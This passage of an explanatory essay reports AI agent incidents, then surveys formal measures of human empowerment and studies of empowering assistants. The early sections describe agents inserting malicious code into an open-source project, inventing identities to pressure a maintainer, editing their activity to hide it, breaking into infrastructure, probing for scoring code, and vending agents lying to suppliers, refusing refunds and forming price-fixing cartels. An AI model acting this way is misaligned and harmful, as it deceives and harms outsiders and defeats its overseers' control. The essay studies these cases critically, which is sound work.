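That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project because it expected this to help with the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files to real people, hoping they or their AI tools would run them. Another agent left public offers to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions that later agents found and used.

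A maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut everything down within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

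AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and never told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. This mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI also could not tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

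This seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected one. OpenAI and AISI both published long lists of their own mistakes, and OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The July cases are unusually well documented, but the behaviour itself is less unusual. METR (2025) had already found models cheating on its tests while aware that users did not want this. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies by the summer of 2026.

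### Agents told to make money

OpenAI and AISI did not want their agents to attack outsiders, but an owner might be happier with the agents that Andon Labs, an AI testing company, uses to run simulated vending machines. These agents buy stock, set prices, haggle with suppliers and deal with complaints, and they try to end up with as much money as possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each run lasts a simulated year and that a model's score is its average over five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

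In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, Futurism reported, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds and listed this among the year's successful strategies because it had "saved hundreds of dollars". It got a 40% discount from one supplier after falsely saying that it bought from nobody else. In Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel. These details come from Claude World, a secondary source.

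It is unclear how much the dishonesty helped. Hundreds of dollars in refunds is a small part of a profit of about $7,500, though the discount may have been worth more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman, quoted in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), had an obvious interest in the comparison. But dishonesty may have helped, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the next Claude model formed fewer cartels, showed none of its predecessors' deception and earned less.

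The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a newer Anthropic model that formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation. In one run, it planned to create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain" by making a competitor buy stock from it.

Andon Labs then had Claude Opus 5 compete against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

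Opus 5 also broke the most agreements, with 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. It offered a competitor bulk discounts if the competitor followed its retail prices, and it ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. TechFeed, which reported these details, also says that Opus 5, unlike Opus 4.6, did not promise customers refunds and then fail to pay them.

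The number of broken agreements shows how much other sellers could trust each agent, but it is a poor measure of harm. A seller who breaks a price-fixing deal hurts the other members of the cartel but gives customers a lower price. Ignoring refunds and lying to suppliers are clearer cases of harm, because the agent gains exactly what someone else loses.

This resembles the case of the kitchen firm whose agents paid small suppliers late. The agents pursue the owner's profit without regard to what customers, suppliers and competitors want. A real owner might object too, since price-fixing is illegal in most countries and she could be liable for it. If she told a human manager to make as much money as possible, she would expect him to stay within the law. In the simulation, the agents often did not treat the instruction as having that limit.

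### A score, or power?

The agents seem to have wanted access to Hugging Face's systems because it might help them pass a test. One agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others, hoped the systems were connected to the ExploitGym exercises. When the search found no connection, the agent apparently lost interest in the attack, although its run ended soon afterwards.

Some agents also gave up their own runs by volunteering for experiments that would probably make them fail their exercise, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One that still had a very large budget of computing time hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed it had already spoiled its chance of passing but could still help the others. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will try to stay in operation because doing so helps them achieve their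 goals. This agent thought it had little left to gain by continuing, so its sacrifice is not clear evidence against that prediction.

The same records contain behaviour that instrumental convergence does predict. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own exercises and were collecting access and information because these might be useful to the group. The agents broke into OpenAI's research cluster after the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, so there is less independent evidence about their motives in that final week.

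An agent may seek power to get a score, but once it passes its exercise, it no longer needs someone else's servers. The vending agents had a year to pursue a goal that more money always advanced, and two of them tried to control a competitor's supplies or prices. This is a small sample from a simulation, but it fits the idea that open-ended goals give agents more reason to make other people depend on them.

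None of these reports describes an agent working towards lasting control over people, but they also cannot show that the agents would behave well if they had a chance to gain it. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The intrusion caused harm even though the agents' goal was narrow. They were running elsewhere and trying to pass a test, and as a result Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers for a time.

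### How much of this came from the tests?

OpenAI's setup encouraged cheating. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that came up on the message board. The agents also ran without many of the protections in OpenAI's products. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

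That is a large reduction, but its value depends on the starting rate and the number of runs. If 10% of runs had gone wrong without the protections, 0.1% would go wrong with them, or a thousand in every million. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch something unfamiliar.

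The tendency came partly from training, not only from the tests. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code more and more often as training went on. The training had rewarded this, much as a purchasing agent's training might reward it for always choosing the biggest supplier. The consequences also extended beyond the tests to Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer, neither of whom had agreed to take part. AI companies regularly run their most capable models internally before the usual product safeguards are in place.

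The vending results are easier to dismiss because nobody lost any money. If a model treats the exercise as a game, a false claim to a supplier may be like a bluff in poker. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably do the same. Until someone does, the simulations are a reason to test agents carefully before they run real businesses, but they don't show how often such agents would cheat real customers.

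Developers publish their own measurements of misalignment when they release a model. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and less misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Five days later, Andon Labs published the results in which Opus 5 lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements. Andon Labs had found no deception in its earlier tests of Opus 4.8, so the two companies appear to rank these models in opposite orders. They could both be right, because Anthropic used standard audits, while Andon Labs had the agents compete for money over a simulated year, which is closer to what a business owner would ask of them.

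## How can a person's power be measured?

Audits and simulations measure what AI agents do, but finding out whether people have lost power also requires measuring what people could still bring about if they tried. Researchers have proposed two formal measures of this. Information-theoretic empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into future states of the world. Individual power combines a person's chances of attaining each of many possible goals if she pursued it. The two measures agree in easy cases but can disagree completely in others.

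### Actions as messages

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed the information-theoretic measure in *Empowerment*. They wanted a single measure of how good a situation is for any animal or robot. More sugar nearby helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee and more money helps a person. They suggested that all three help because they open up more options.

Counting the actions that someone could take isn't enough to measure her power, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of communication, in which a sender transmits a signal and a receiver gets something that may differ from it. They treat what a person does as the signal sent, and the state she later perceives as the signal received. Her actions have made a difference if the later state carries information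 about which action she took.

Mutual information measures how much it carries. If A is her action and S′ is the later state, then

$$I(A;S')=\sum_{a,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid a)}{p(s')}$$

Here p(a) is how often she takes action a, p(s′ | a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the overall chance of that state. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

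A woman in a lift can press one button to go to a garden or another to go to a library. If she presses each button half the time, each destination has a probability of 1/2, which rises to 1 once she presses its button. Anyone who knows where she ended up also knows which button she pressed. The mutual information between the button and the destination is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2), or 1 bit.

If she always chose the garden, the mutual information would be zero, even though she could have gone to the library at any time. To measure what she could do, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over all the ways in which she might act:

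$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Suppose someone adds a third button that also leads to the garden. If she pressed all three equally often, the mutual information would be 0.92 bits. The maximum is still 1 bit, which she reaches by pressing the library button half the time, so the extra button leaves her empowerment unchanged. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), whose introduction to the subject is also called *Empowerment*, stress that the best pattern of presses is used only to score her situation, not to predict how she will behave.

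When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which a walker can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. On open floor she can reach five squares in one move, which gives 2.32 bits. At the end of a dead-end corridor she can reach two, which gives 1 bit, and walled in on every side she can reach only her own square, which gives 0 bits. For longer plans, the formula treats a whole sequence of moves as one action and uses the state at the end of the sequence.

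The original measure counts only influence that a person perceives. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never notices any effect, this adds nothing to his empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see it happen. Likewise, an official whose signature changes the lives of distant families has no empowerment over them unless news of them reaches her. Other versions use the state of the whole world and would count her influence on those families.

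Empowerment is appealing largely because it can be measured without knowing what a person wants. As Salge and colleagues observe, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no wine to open. But a measure that ignores goals can't be used to tell whether a person's options include anything she might want.

### The chance of attaining each possible goal

Heitzig and Potham make this criticism in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their alternative begins with a list of goals that a person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world, and she attains it when the world enters one of them. Her capability for a goal is the chance that she would attain it if she pursued it, reduced for delay:

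$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if events end in } s \text{ without attaining } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As in Turner and colleagues' model, γ is the discount rate, and the expectation is over the possible next states. With γ at 0.9, a goal she is certain to attain in three steps has a capability of about 0.73. Heitzig and Potham also give six axioms for capability, but more than one formula satisfies them. They chose the simplest and acknowledge that this was a pragmatic decision.

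They then combine her capabilities for all the goals into her individual power:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

If she can choose with certainty among k goals, this comes to log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much more a reliable option counts than an unreliable one.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the measure's form from axioms. They require that it treat all goals alike and that it rise when a person becomes more capable of attaining any of them. If she is equally capable of attaining some goal in two situations, that goal should not affect which situation gives her more power. Adding a goal that she has no chance of attaining should change nothing. It follows that each goal contributes separately to a sum, and power rises with the sum.

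Under another axiom, power increases when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. A guaranteed trip to the garden with no chance of the library then gives more power than an even chance of each. This requires a goal's contribution to power to grow more than proportionally with its capability. Delaying all goals equally should also never change which of two situations gives more power. To meet both requirements, the contribution must be the capability raised to a fixed exponent above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring power to add up across separate areas of life. If her choices at work and at home do not affect each other, and each of her goals combines a work goal with a home goal, her total power should be the sum of her power at work and her power at home.

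Of the axioms, people are most likely to dispute the preference for reliability, because someone might reasonably feel freer with a decent chance at many things than with one guarantee. The axioms also leave the size of the exponent ζ open, so choosing it is partly a value judgement. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2. A person with a 10% chance at each of 100 goals then has as much power as a person with one certain goal, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. With an exponent of 1, she would have as much power as someone with ten certain goals. With an exponent of 3, she would have a tenth as much as someone with one certain goal.

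Calculating any of this requires a model of what the person would do to pursue each goal. The model can allow for mistakes, social norms and what she expects from others. It averages other people's behaviour over the goals they might have. Turner's definition of power also averages over possible goals, but it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. If the woman in the lobby presses the wrong button one time in ten, her capability for each destination is 0.9 and her power is log₂ 1.62, or about 0.70 bits, but her empowerment is still 1 bit. It seems right that a person who knows how to use her surroundings has more power than one who doesn't. But whoever builds the model then has some control over the result, and Heitzig and Potham themselves warn of "wishful thinking", particularly about how people behave.

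### Four ways to wire a lift

Suppose the woman has only two possible goals, the garden and the library. She gets one trip, there is no discounting, and ζ is 2. She starts in the lobby, so she has attained neither goal.

If both buttons work, her capability for each goal is 1. Her individual power is log₂(1 + 1), which is 1 bit, the same as her empowerment.

Now suppose that the lift goes to either floor with equal probability, whichever button she presses. Her destination no longer carries any information about which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 0. She still has a 1/2 chance of reaching the floor she wants, so her capabilities are both 1/2. Their squares add up to 1/2, and her individual power is −1.

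Individual power is lower here because it also penalises unpredictability. For a fully rational person who makes a single choice among outcomes that are each a separate goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least

$$\max_{p(a)}\left[I(A;S')-(\zeta-1)\,H(S'\mid A)\right]$$

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once she has acted. The coin leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so this comes to 0 − 1 = −1, exactly her individual power.

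A negative score is possible only because she starts without having attained any goal. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, so being in the lobby would count as attaining one too. The working lift would then score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the coin-tossing lift log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 bits. The working lift is still better, but by 1 bit instead of 2. Saying how many bits of power someone has lost therefore means little without the list of goals.

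In the third lift, the wires are crossed, so the garden button leads to the library and the library button leads to the garden. The woman does not know this. Her destination still shows which button she pressed, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. But whichever place she wants to reach, she ends up at the other one. Both capabilities are therefore 0, and her individual power is minus infinity, because the logarithm falls without limit as the sum approaches zero.

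Empowerment is partly right about this lift, because she does control where it goes, and if she had a second trip she would probably swap the buttons. But empowerment counts control that she could use if she knew the wiring, whereas individual power depends on what she would do with her actual beliefs. Empowerment can account for some kinds of ignorance, but not for confident error. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of someone who knows the state of the world from that of someone who does not. If the wires were equally likely to be straight or crossed and she couldn't tell which, her empowerment in the second sense would be 0.

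In the last lift, the two buttons do nothing, but she can switch each of ten lamps on or off. The lamps allow 1,024 patterns, so her empowerment is 10 bits, ten times what it was in the working lift. She can't reach the garden or the library, so her individual power is again minus infinity.

### What her journey reveals about her goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) connects the two measures through a third, called goal revelation. Suppose an observer considers each of the woman's possible goals equally likely. Goal revelation is the average amount of information, in bits, that he gains about her goal by watching what happens. This is the mutual information between her goal and the course of events.

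With working buttons, he learns her goal as soon as she arrives, so goal revelation is 1 bit. With the coin toss, he learns nothing. With the crossed wires, goal revelation is still 1 bit if he knows about the wiring, because he can infer from her arrival at the library that she wanted the garden. With the lamps, he learns nothing if she only tries to reach her goal. She could use them to signal what she wants, but he would still learn at most 1 bit, because there are only two possible goals.

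| Lift | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working buttons | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Crossed wires | 1 bit | 1 bit | minus infinity |
| Ten lamps | 10 bits | 0 | minus infinity |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these quantities always obey a chain of bounds:

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

G is the person's goal and ξ is the course of events, so I(G; ξ) is goal revelation. I(A → ξ) is the information that her actual behaviour carries into events. B(s) is a minimum for goal revelation, calculated from her individual power.

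The two bounds on the right are fairly intuitive. Her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so events can't contain more information about her goal than about her actions. Empowerment is the maximum of the information about her actions over all the ways she could act, and the way she actually acts is one of these, so that information can't exceed her empowerment.

The bound on the left requires goals that exclude one another. If she usually attains what she pursues, the observer can guess that she wanted whatever she got, and he will usually be right. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts a low rate of wrong guesses into a minimum amount of information. With N goals,

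$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I(s)}}{N}$$

where e is an upper limit on how often he guesses wrong and h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. If e exceeds the error rate of random guessing, that rate replaces it, so B never drops below zero.

Suppose the lift goes to the correct floor 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. With an exponent of 1, e is 0.1 and B is 0.53 bits. Actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer learns her goal on every trip unless the lift breaks down. If somebody crosses the wires, goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, but B drops to zero because she never reaches her goal.

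High individual power therefore guarantees that events reveal a person's goal and that she has at least that much empowerment, but high empowerment or high goal revelation doesn't guarantee that she gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four goals and three steps, in which one interface is a board of seven irrelevant switches and the other lets the person attain any of the four goals. The board gives her 9 bits of empowerment, while the useful interface gives her only 3.7. Adding switches or steps can make this gap arbitrarily large, so an AI system trained to maximise a user's empowerment could give her the board instead.

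They also tested how often the measures agree in situations not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight possible actions and five possible outcomes. Each outcome was a possible goal, and she chose the action most likely to achieve hers. The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and B 0.274.

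Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state out of 50 in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and B did so in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Even when the picks differed, they were usually close. The state with the highest B ranked on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But agreement declined as the researchers added actions and outcomes. The setup also favoured agreement because it had no crossed wires or irrelevant lamps. An AI system that designs the interfaces people use could introduce both.

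According to the paper, Anthropic's Claude did the derivations and wrote the code, and other Claude instances and Google's Gemini checked the mathematics. Readers may want to wait for independent mathematicians to check the general proofs before relying on them, though the small examples are easy to confirm by hand.

The same paper proposes a version for systems already in use. It needs only two figures from usage records: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the possible goals a typical session satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are eight possible goals, a typical session satisfies two of them, and people attain the one they pursue 90% of the time. Chance alone would give 25%, and the difference implies at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation. This version is more practical because nobody has to estimate what people would have done with other goals. But the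 records have to include what each person was trying to do, which is often the hardest thing to find out. The formula also gives a positive result, 0.42 bits, if people never attain what they pursue, because consistent failure reveals their goals too. Anyone using it to watch for disempowerment would therefore also have to check the success rate.

### What the numbers leave out

Her individual power excluded the lamps only because their patterns were not on the list of goals. If all 1,024 patterns were added, her individual power in the useless lift would be 10 bits, the same as her empowerment. Thorstad objects that the result of counting states depends on how the modeller divides up the world, and the same objection applies to counting goals. The axiom that treats all goals alike makes this problem more serious, because it gives a choice among a thousand sock colours more weight than a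 choice between two governments. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive realistic lists of goals from what language models have learned about people. Such lists might exclude the lamps, but they would not settle how much choosing a government should count compared with choosing socks.

Individual power can also be high for someone who is comfortable but has no influence. Suppose machines keep a woman warm, fed and healthy whatever she does. If these are three of her possible goals, she has a capability of 1 for each, and her individual power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while her empowerment is 0. This happens because capability is the chance that she gets something if she pursues it, without subtracting the chance that she would have got it anyway. The problem is smaller when goals exclude one another, because the chances for a person without influence then add up to at most 1, so her individual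 power cannot exceed 0. But many real goals are compatible, so it would help to report both individual power and empowerment.

Neither measure depends on what a person currently wants, so neither detects manipulation of her goals. If the library is inconvenient for an assistant's owner and the assistant therefore persuades the woman in the lobby to prefer the garden, both buttons still work and her score does not change. Sharma and colleagues would count this as disempowerment if the new preference is not authentically hers. Oberman does judge a person's losses by her original goals, but he leaves for future work the case in which her goals change. Judging by original goals would also make someone who changes her mind for good reasons appear to have lost something.

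False beliefs can even raise a person's score on a measure based on attainment. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that two people may both get more of what they want if each wrongly expects the other to cooperate. The measure then counts the deception as a gain in power.

A person's understanding affects her individual power only through the model of how she acts. The owner of the kitchen firm may get whatever she asks of her purchasing agents and score highly, even if she cannot follow their forty-thousand-line log. If the modeller thought the agents had a 20% chance of ignoring the owner, all her capabilities would fall by a fifth and her power would fall by 0.64 bits. But a modeller who understands the agents no better than she does has little basis for choosing between 20% and zero, so the score would be least reliable when the agents are hardest to understand.

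Both measures fall when other people get in the way. Suppose a stranger shares the lift and presses buttons at random, and the lift obeys each of them half the time. The woman reaches her goal 75% of the time, so her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.19 and her individual power to 0.17. If the lift obeys the stranger nine times out of ten, her empowerment falls almost to zero. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of interference in empowerment by treating everyone else's actions as noise. In its simulation, two linked pendulums each acted to increase their own empowerment. One came to dominate when their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated when their strengths were similar.

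A person's standing can fall without such interference. If all her neighbours gain ten times as many options and none of them obstructs her, her score stays the same, although she may matter much less to anyone's decisions. Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores into a total for a population:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

I_h is the power of person h, and the parameter ξ (xi) protects those with the least power. If four people have 1 bit each, ξ is 2, and one of them drops to no bits, no gain to the other three can make up for the loss. But the total rises whenever one person gains and nobody else's score falls. For example, if three people have 1 bit each, ξ is 1, and one of them rises to 10 bits, the total goes from −0.58 to almost 0, although the other two now live beside somebody far more powerful. Heitzig and Potham write that they have not studied people's ability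 to influence each other's power, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by power.

### Indicators for a whole society

No one can calculate these measures for a country. Even the walker in the maze, with five possible moves at each step, has almost ten million sequences of ten moves. The calculation for a country would require a model of millions of people, all their possible goals and what each person would do to attain them. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a single number from 0 to 1, but they offer it as shorthand rather than a calibrated scale, and it doesn't show how influence is divided among people.

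Researchers who want to track gradual disempowerment use indirect indicators. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) proposes separate measures for the economy, culture and politics, such as AI's share of GDP for the economy. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, is meant to collect such indicators.

AI's share of the economy could rise while most people gained power, if they owned the AI systems and could direct them. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes a similar objection to AI adoption figures. If everyone used AI to write all their code, programmers might have lost control of their work, or they might just be getting more done. The essay suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and other social research on how people use AI in a particular job or industry. Interviews would help tell these two cases apart, though people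 don't always notice a gradual loss of control.

Other proposed measures concern who controls AI itself. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues outline a combined indicator of how power shifts among the groups that build AI, use it or live with its effects. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani presents an index of how far affected people can shape the objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment of AI systems. This is close to measuring whether people can correct a detached goal. But Mushkani's index would miss people who lose influence because nobody needs their work any more, even if they had a say in how the AI was designed.

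The longest record comes from research on democracy. International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes data from 155 indicators covering 174 countries from 1975 to 2025, with no single overall score. This gives researchers a baseline from before modern AI, which the newer indices lack. But the indicators weren't designed to detect AI's influence, and a country might keep competitive elections while its ministers approve whatever their AI systems recommend.

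A more direct indicator of individual power may be how often people succeed when they try to change something. An office that uses AI to decide benefit claims could publish how many people appeal and how many of them get the decision changed. If the success rate fell from 40% to 5% while the quality of the appeals stayed the same, claimants would have lost power over those decisions. The office would also need to survey people who never appealed, since those who expect to lose may not try. The success rate could stay at 40% even if most claimants had given up.

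## What happens when an AI is built to empower people?

Anyone who can measure a person's power, even roughly, can train an AI agent to increase it. The agent can then help her without knowing what she wants. Researchers had discussed this idea for some years before *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested it with real users. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer her goal guesses wrong and opens only B. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

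They compared the two approaches on a grid where an agent could move the heavy blocks that trapped a simulated person. The guessing agent always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one of them was right. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. Sometimes it put a block on the square she was trying to reach. She then waited beside the block, so the agent learned nothing more about her goal. The empowering agent succeeded every time, though she needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other agent guessed well.

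Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked landing site. A software copilot that could not see the site adjusted their steering. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose training also rewarded the spread of places the craft could reach, a rough substitute for empowerment. The second copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which helped most players guide it to the site, although it gave them less control over the side thrusters. But when Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented landing, because a craft can reach many more places from the air than from the ground.

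Their shortcut worked poorly on harder tasks. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to estimate how much information a person's actions carry about later states. They call this effective empowerment, because it depends on how the person behaves rather than on the best use she could make of her options. They tested an assistant based on this measure in Overcooked, a cooking game, with software playing the human. In a cramped kitchen, the software and the new assistant together scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the earlier method.

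Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on a person's average success. The proof assumes that she favours better actions, that she can eventually reach any state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which real goals are not. A higher lower bound also doesn't guarantee more success. If the bound rose from 2 to 3 while her success fell from 10 to 4, the theorem would still hold and she would be worse off.

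### Leaving the choices to the programmer

Coding assistants often write a long block of code that is right except for one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to stop before it has to make such an assumption. When what a programmer types is predictable, it carries little information about how the program will turn out, so she gives up little by letting an assistant type it.

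The researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next words were. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, the threshold might be 80% and the next four words might have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 30%. The overall probability is about 86% after three words and 26% after four, so the assistant writes three and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

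Eighteen people each spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they preferred this one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.08% of them, compared with 6.18% for the untrained assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Both acceptance rates are low, and the study used only competitive programming problems. When another language model played the programmer, the method nearly tripled the success rate compared with a more conventional form of training.

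This is evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right time, but weaker evidence that the assistant empowers them. Predictability sets only an upper limit on how much a choice matters. A variable's name can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, while a very predictable default might commit the programmer to something she would have rejected if she had thought about it.

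### The person next to the user

An assistant that empowers its user may do so at someone else's expense. A manager's scheduling assistant, for example, might keep reserving the few good meeting rooms, so that her colleagues can't plan their own work. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study this with a bystander, someone who shares the space but whom the assistant isn't trying to help. They define her disempowerment by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings:

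$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

J_B is the bystander's effective empowerment summed over the episode, with later steps discounted. If J_B is 20 bits with the reference assistant and 14 bits with the trained one, the trained assistant has lowered it by 6 bits.

Their theorem concerns actions that help the user but reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least a certain amount. If the trained assistant takes more of these actions than the reference assistant, and the extra ones reduce her empowerment by more than its other behaviour increases it, it disempowers her. For example, if it takes ten extra actions that each reduce her empowerment by at least half a bit, she loses at least 5 bits. If she gains at most 3 bits in other ways, she loses at least 2 overall. The theorem is close to simple arithmetic, and it can't predict how often assistants will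 behave this way. But it does locate the problem in the assistant's choices, because an opportunity to harm the bystander has no effect unless the assistant takes it.

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goal, and when either arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. Some assistants learned to raise the user's empowerment, while others learned to infer her goal and help her reach it. The baseline assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, out of 100 layouts for each level of ability.

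| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The rate fell from 56% to 31% when an assistant that raised the user's empowerment could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. The power to freeze the bystander made things much worse only when the assistant was inferring the user's goal. They suspect that such an assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant that raises empowerment has less reason to stop her because its calculation already assumes that she moves at random.

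Some assistants harmed the bystander by staying on her goal, and others by building a narrow gap and standing in it. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left her there. She counts as disempowered because an assistant acting at random would eventually have moved the box trapping her. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, she would have lost nothing. The 27–96% range therefore depends on the baseline, and it is the share of layouts with a loss, not the size of the losses.

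A gridworld can show that an assistant may harm a bystander without any hostile goal, and that changing only the assistant's objective changes how often this happens. It can't show how often real assistants will harm bystanders. The program that generated these layouts placed boxes around the user, so the assistant always had someone to free in a cramped space. The bystander also couldn't complain, negotiate or learn to avoid the assistant.

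One remedy is to have the assistant raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. The researchers weighted both people equally and acknowledge that nobody knows the right weights.

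### An objective for many people

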